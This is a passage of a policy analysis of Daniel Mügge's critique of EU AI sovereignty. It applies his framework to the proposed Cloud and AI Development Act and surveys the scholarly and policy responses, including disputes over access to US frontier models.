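Mügge has moved closer to the Commission on the question of whom independence serves. The disappearance test identifies dangerous dependence but gives citizens no more power over the replacement. A European version of Teams would pass even if it let managers monitor their staff just as closely. Favouring European suppliers in procurement does not make them answerable to the public either. Tech Policy Press' *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* identifies the underlying assumption in EU industrial policy that European AI companies naturally share Europe's strategic interests.

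He could reduce this tension by proposing conditions on public money, such as consulting workers or limiting surveillance. *AI & Innovation* contains no such conditions, and its examples mostly concern the welfare of people in rich countries. The obligations to people elsewhere he had stressed a year earlier are almost absent.

Europe can also gain only limited independence in the near future. According to the announcement of the Copenhagen lecture, European firms need American hardware and funding to keep progressing. The chips and capital behind advanced AI would be much harder to replace than a messaging service, and Europe could not do so quickly.

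### The three questions applied to a new law

The European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* on 3 June 2026 as part of its technological sovereignty package. The act would combine purchasing rules for cloud services with support for AI and data centres. It is a good test of Mügge's framework because he had not seen the text when he devised the framework. The answers that follow apply his three questions and are not his own verdict.

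The proposal addresses the question of whom sovereignty is for mainly in terms of jurisdiction. The Commission defines the problem as foreign control. Three non-European companies hold over 70% of Europe's cloud market, while EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. The Commission proposes a scale of four "assurance levels" for cloud services. Public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least level 1, for which providers assess themselves. For activities that matter for public order, they would need services at levels 2 to 4, which independent auditors check.

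Citizens would gain some protection, because foreign authorities would find it harder to obtain their data or interrupt a public service. But the Commission lists the risks of depending on foreign-controlled providers, such as espionage, sabotage and economic coercion, and not the risks of bad automated decisions.

Even the jurisdictional ambition is limited. The definition of a cloud service excludes the AI system and its underlying model, so a ministry could apparently satisfy the cloud rules while running an American model on European servers. Public bodies buying AI systems would have to give credit for European added value, but the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and does not want this credit to decide the contract.

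The proposed law more clearly supports joining the AI race. Its first recital, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, commits the EU to becoming "a global leader" in AI. The Commission wants to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years and give scarce computing time to projects in frontier AI, the most capable models. Each member state would need a national strategy in line with an "AI first" principle, under which organisations should consider what AI could do for them while taking account of the risks. This is milder than an instruction to adopt AI, but it still makes adoption the starting point. The purchasing rules are an exception, since a government might want a secure cloud without wanting to lead in AI.

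People outside the EU could benefit from parts of the proposal. Public bodies that release their software under open-source licences would have to list it in a connected catalogue, so a health ministry in Ghana could find and reuse it. At level 3, the Commission could also accept providers from countries with sufficient safeguards. In the recitals, however, other countries appear mostly as sources of risk or trading partners. The Commission wants companies to collect and prepare more data for training robots, but does not mention the people who would do that work.

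The proposal would require governments to designate special zones for data centres and, in choosing them, to consider carbon emissions, the reuse of waste heat and a preference for previously developed land. But projects in those zones would qualify for faster environmental assessments. Mügge's 2024 complaint about the Commission's reluctance to slow down still applies.

Mügge's point about vagueness also holds, at least partly. Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counts 72 uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in the proposal's 129 pages and finds no definition. The four levels do give the term a practical meaning for cloud contracts, because a provider either meets the criteria or does not, but they don't settle what Europe should use a sovereign cloud for.

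Parliament and the Council can both still amend the Commission's text. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal on 3 August. MEPs who regret what happened to the AI Act could use the negotiations to try again, for example by requiring public bodies to consult their staff before buying an AI system.

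## How the argument was received and opposed

Other scholars have cited *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* without arguing with it much. Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal, and several of the studies most relevant to Mügge's claims do not cite him. The most serious challenge is the argument that Europe cannot protect anyone's rights without powerful AI of its own, though it was not made in response to Mügge.

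### Scholars who cite him

Coletti, Ducci and Moro (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty and the EU’s Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, cite Mügge's article four times, always in passing, and never address its three questions. Two citations support background statements about "AI made in Europe" and the EU's position in the AI race, and the other two concern the definition of AI and the link between regulation and security.

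Their conclusion is nevertheless nearly the opposite of his. They analysed 20 official documents, including the White Paper that Mügge uses, and sorted the stories that EU institutions tell about AI and Europe. The most common theme they found in the AI Act was "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. They conclude that the EU has become a "norm entrepreneur", an actor that gets others to adopt its standards, and that it defends liberal values while China neglects rights and the United States leaves AI to the market.

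Much of the disagreement comes from how Coletti and her co-authors designed their study. They divide digital sovereignty into state control of infrastructure, competitive domestic industries, and the protection of citizens, then concentrate on the last because the EU's narrative seems to emphasize it. Mügge wants to know how much weight citizens get when their interests conflict with those of governments and industry, and he can't learn that from a study that sets governments and industry aside. They also chose not to examine how the EU put its narratives into practice, so their method would not detect it if the Commission talked constantly about people but spent its money on data centres.

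A 2018 Commission text is awkward for Mügge because it plainly rejects the idea of a race, describing AI as "not so much a question of winning or losing a race" as of embracing its opportunities ethically. But the same passage begins by noting that America leads and that China aims to lead by 2030. Coletti and colleagues also found enough talk of Europe as a competitor and as lagging behind to give each theme its own category. An expert group advising the Commission called trustworthy AI the foundation on which Europe could build leadership in cutting-edge systems. The documents seem to present ethics as Europe's way of competing, which is closer to Mügge's reading than the 2018 quotation suggests.

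*Artificial Intelligence as Cognitive Infrastructure* comes closer to building on his work. It is presented as an extension of existing criticism of digital sovereignty, including Mügge's, and treats AI as something the whole economy depends on, like electricity, rather than as a separate product. Its central claim is that a regulator's authority increasingly depends on power over infrastructure, not only on the appeal of its norms. Mügge might not welcome this extension, because he asked what Europe's independence should be for, while the paper is about whether Europe still has enough power to govern. A reader who accepts its answer would probably want Europe to build more AI.

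### Studies that bear on his claims without citing him

Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026), in *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, trace how the AI Act was made, using official documents and interviews with EU officials. They find that domestic concerns, such as citizens' safety and rights, drove the law at first, and that rivalry with the United States and China became more important later. Mügge, by contrast, finds the logic of a global AI race as far back as the 2018 strategy. Both can be right if the Commission designed its investment plans to compete with rivals but wrote the law to protect citizens.

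Vanhoonacker and colleagues give Mügge more support in their account of the lobbying. They cite a study by Céleste Bonnamy, who identified 427 organisations that lobbied on the AI Act between 2020 and 2024, in 1,111 meetings with the Commission and members of Parliament. In June 2023, 150 businesses, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that heavy rules for foundation models would harm Europe's competitiveness. Google and Microsoft also lobbied for lighter rules, as did the French company Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha, both backed by their governments. According to Vanhoonacker and colleagues, these companies kept general-purpose AI largely exempt from human rights checks but could not prevent a binding law.

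This is the alliance between governments and European companies that Mügge describes. It is better evidence than a strategy paper because it shows who wanted a change and got it. However, the account of the outcome comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the companies might describe their success more modestly. The episode also complicates the jurisdictional reading, since American and European companies were on the same side on this question, opposed by people who wanted stronger safeguards.

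Other parts of the study count against Mügge's argument. The Commission's consultation on the White Paper drew 1,215 contributions, about a third of them from individuals and 13% from civil society, so the policy was not made in secret. The Commission also helped negotiate a treaty on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states. Eleven countries from outside Europe joined the talks. When the treaty seemed likely to cover only public authorities, the Commission worked to keep private companies within its scope, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about the success of European firms.

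In *‘Having Your (Digital) Cake and Eating It’*, Lucenti, Bonnamy and colleagues (2026) support Mügge's argument about vagueness. They studied 64 speeches, strategies and partnership texts. They describe the ambiguity of digital sovereignty as deliberate and say it let the EU build consensus among governments with different interests. This goes further than Mügge's "rallying flag", which requires only that vagueness had this effect.

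Lucenti and colleagues are more optimistic than Mügge about what happened next. They find that the EU reconciled openness with autonomy by seeking closer ties with like-minded countries while reducing its dependence on rivals. But Mügge raised different conflicts. A trade agreement with Japan can make Europe both more open and more secure without giving a warehouse worker any say over the software that sets her shifts. One would also expect official texts to agree when they share a slogan that everyone can support. Lucenti and colleagues themselves doubt whether the EU has the resources and political will to make the choices its narrative requires.

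Their evidence is more of a problem for Mügge's claim that the EU neglects people elsewhere. In 2021 the EU launched the Global Gateway, a programme to invest up to €300 billion in infrastructure abroad by 2027, with about half meant for Africa. The programme covers internet cables, data infrastructure and AI, and includes a promise to consider "underserved regions and populations". This is a far bigger commitment than anything in the AI strategy papers, so Mügge's finding partly reflects which documents he read.

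The programme's motives fit Mügge's account better. Lucenti and her co-authors interpret the programme as a reaction to China's growing influence, and its language about democratic values as strategic. That rivalry may well bring better internet connections to people in poorer countries, but it gives the EU much less reason to care about those who label data for European companies, since their poor pay doesn't give China an advantage.

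Henriquez Diaz and Celeste (2025), in *EU AI Policies and the Price of Digital Sovereignty*, support the jurisdictional reading most directly. They describe the EU as extending its rules to foreign companies while using subsidies to help bring chips, data and computing power back into Europe. They conclude that the EU is becoming more protectionist and increasingly disadvantages foreign companies, although they attribute part of this to pressure from America and China.

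They also identify a burden on businesses outside the EU that Mügge leaves out of his essays. By one estimate they cite, complying with the AI Act can cost a business up to €333,000. Small companies abroad have to pay such costs without the EU funding available to their European competitors, so some may leave the European market to the tech giants. For example, rules that protect job applicants in Lyon could cause a start-up in Nairobi to lose its European customers. Mügge wants both stronger protection for citizens and a fairer deal for people outside Europe, but these goals conflict here, and he doesn't say in his essays which should take priority.

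*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper about AI and software, includes a conclusion much like Mügge's, that competition shapes European AI policy more than any fundamental alternative does. The conclusion comes from earlier comparative research, so it is a sign of agreement but not new evidence.

### Allies in the policy debate

The closest policy argument to Mügge's is in the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a collection of essays published seven months after his summary for the LSE. Its introduction rejects the "narrow and poorly defined" motives of competitiveness and sovereignty, and raises the questions of what kind of digital future Europe wants, what role AI should play in it, and who will have a say. Mügge asks nearly the same questions, but the overlap is weaker confirmation of his argument because his co-author Leevi Saari is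 a fellow at the institute.

The collection is more specific than Mügge about how public money could harm citizens. Seda Gürses and Sarah Chander warn that budgets may shift towards technologies for surveillance and punishment, which their promoters present as solutions to complex problems. A benefits office with too few caseworkers might, for example, buy a fraud-detection system instead of hiring more people. If the supplier were European, the purchase would count as a success for industrial policy. This is a good reason to attach conditions to public money, but Mügge's 2025 proposals did not attach any. Youngs, who proposes "tech citizenship", shares the complaint about sovereignty but relies more on democratic participation than on spending.

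Supporters of a European tech industry have a practical reason to resist such additions. Replacing American cloud services is already difficult. If the same programme must also improve working conditions, cut emissions and revive democracy, it may achieve none of these aims, and Europe would remain as dependent as before. Mügge can reply that leaving these aims out is also a choice, and that someone will bear the consequences. But an official still couldn't tell from this reply which aims to drop when the money runs out. Mügge has called for a public debate but has not ranked the aims himself.

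### The argument that rights depend on capacity

Henriquez Diaz and Celeste write that the EU cannot effectively defend its fundamental values without a degree of independence. Rights offer little protection if the state cannot enforce them against the companies that supply the technology. The EU's power over American AI companies currently comes mostly from its market, since they would rather follow European rules than lose European customers. That works only if the EU dares to enforce its rules and the US government lets the companies sell to Europe.

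Washington has put pressure on the EU's enforcement of its technology rules. Vanhoonacker and colleagues recount that the second Trump administration threatened punitive tariffs in response to the rules and linked the dispute to America's security guarantees under NATO. The administration also imposed sanctions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner for industry. This pressure is probably the best argument against Mügge's order of priorities, because it suggests that citizens' power over large companies depends on the jurisdictional independence he thinks the Commission overrates.

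In 2026 a group of AI researchers, including Maximilian Negele, published "Europe 2031", a scenario meant to provoke. It argues that Europe must keep up with the most advanced AI or lose its economic and political weight. In July, Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that within days of the scenario's publication the US government had ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to restrict access to its most advanced model for users outside the United States. The scenario had projected such an order for 2029.

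*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* instead describes a "U.S.-ordered shutdown" of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The shutdown disrupted Project Glasswing, in which defenders were using the model to make computer systems safer. Both accounts are second-hand, and the difference between them matters. An order that excluded only foreigners would mean that the United States was willing to put its allies at a disadvantage. A general shutdown would have affected American defenders too, and would look more like a safety measure. The duration also matters, because a few weeks without the model would be a warning, while a permanent ban could leave European banks and hospitals exposed once attackers had a similar model.

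Sevenard and Cook wrote in the same month that the Commission now concedes that the gap between Europe's rule-making and its material capacity will determine its place.

Mügge accepts part of the argument for sovereignty. In March 2024 he noted that Donald Trump's disdain for NATO had further boosted the idea, and a year later he described reliance on American technology as an invitation to extortion. But he does not accept that needing some capacity means Europe has to win a race. Checking whether hiring software discriminates takes inspectors, access to records and courts, not the best model in the world. Capacity doesn't guarantee rights either, since European companies can sell surveillance tools too.

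Mügge's own disappearance test, however, makes Mythos harder to dismiss. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital software before criminals do surely belongs in the same category as security updates for Teams. By his standard, Europe should have a substitute, and a weak one would be of limited use. He does not address this in his essays.

The case for racing also has a gap, because competing at the frontier may not make Europe independent. Henriquez Diaz and Celeste conclude that the EU cannot achieve AI sovereignty on its own in the short to medium term, since it has to get key components from elsewhere. Frederike Kaltheuner of the AI Now Institute, who debated Negele on the Tech Policy Press podcast, argues that Europe's dependence runs deeper than access to frontier models. If a European company trained a model on American chips, Washington could restrict the chips instead. "Europe 2031"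 therefore also has to assume that Europe can catch up far enough and soon enough for the money to buy real protection.

Partnerships might help sooner. The EU already has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, most of which could face the same problem if the United States restricted access for foreigners. Together, the EU and its partners would have more money, engineers and bargaining power than the EU has alone. A joint effort would suit Mügge's concern for people outside the EU better than a purely European project, although it would still leave out poorer countries with little to contribute. A European government that controlled a leading model could become another foreign power able to cut off their access.
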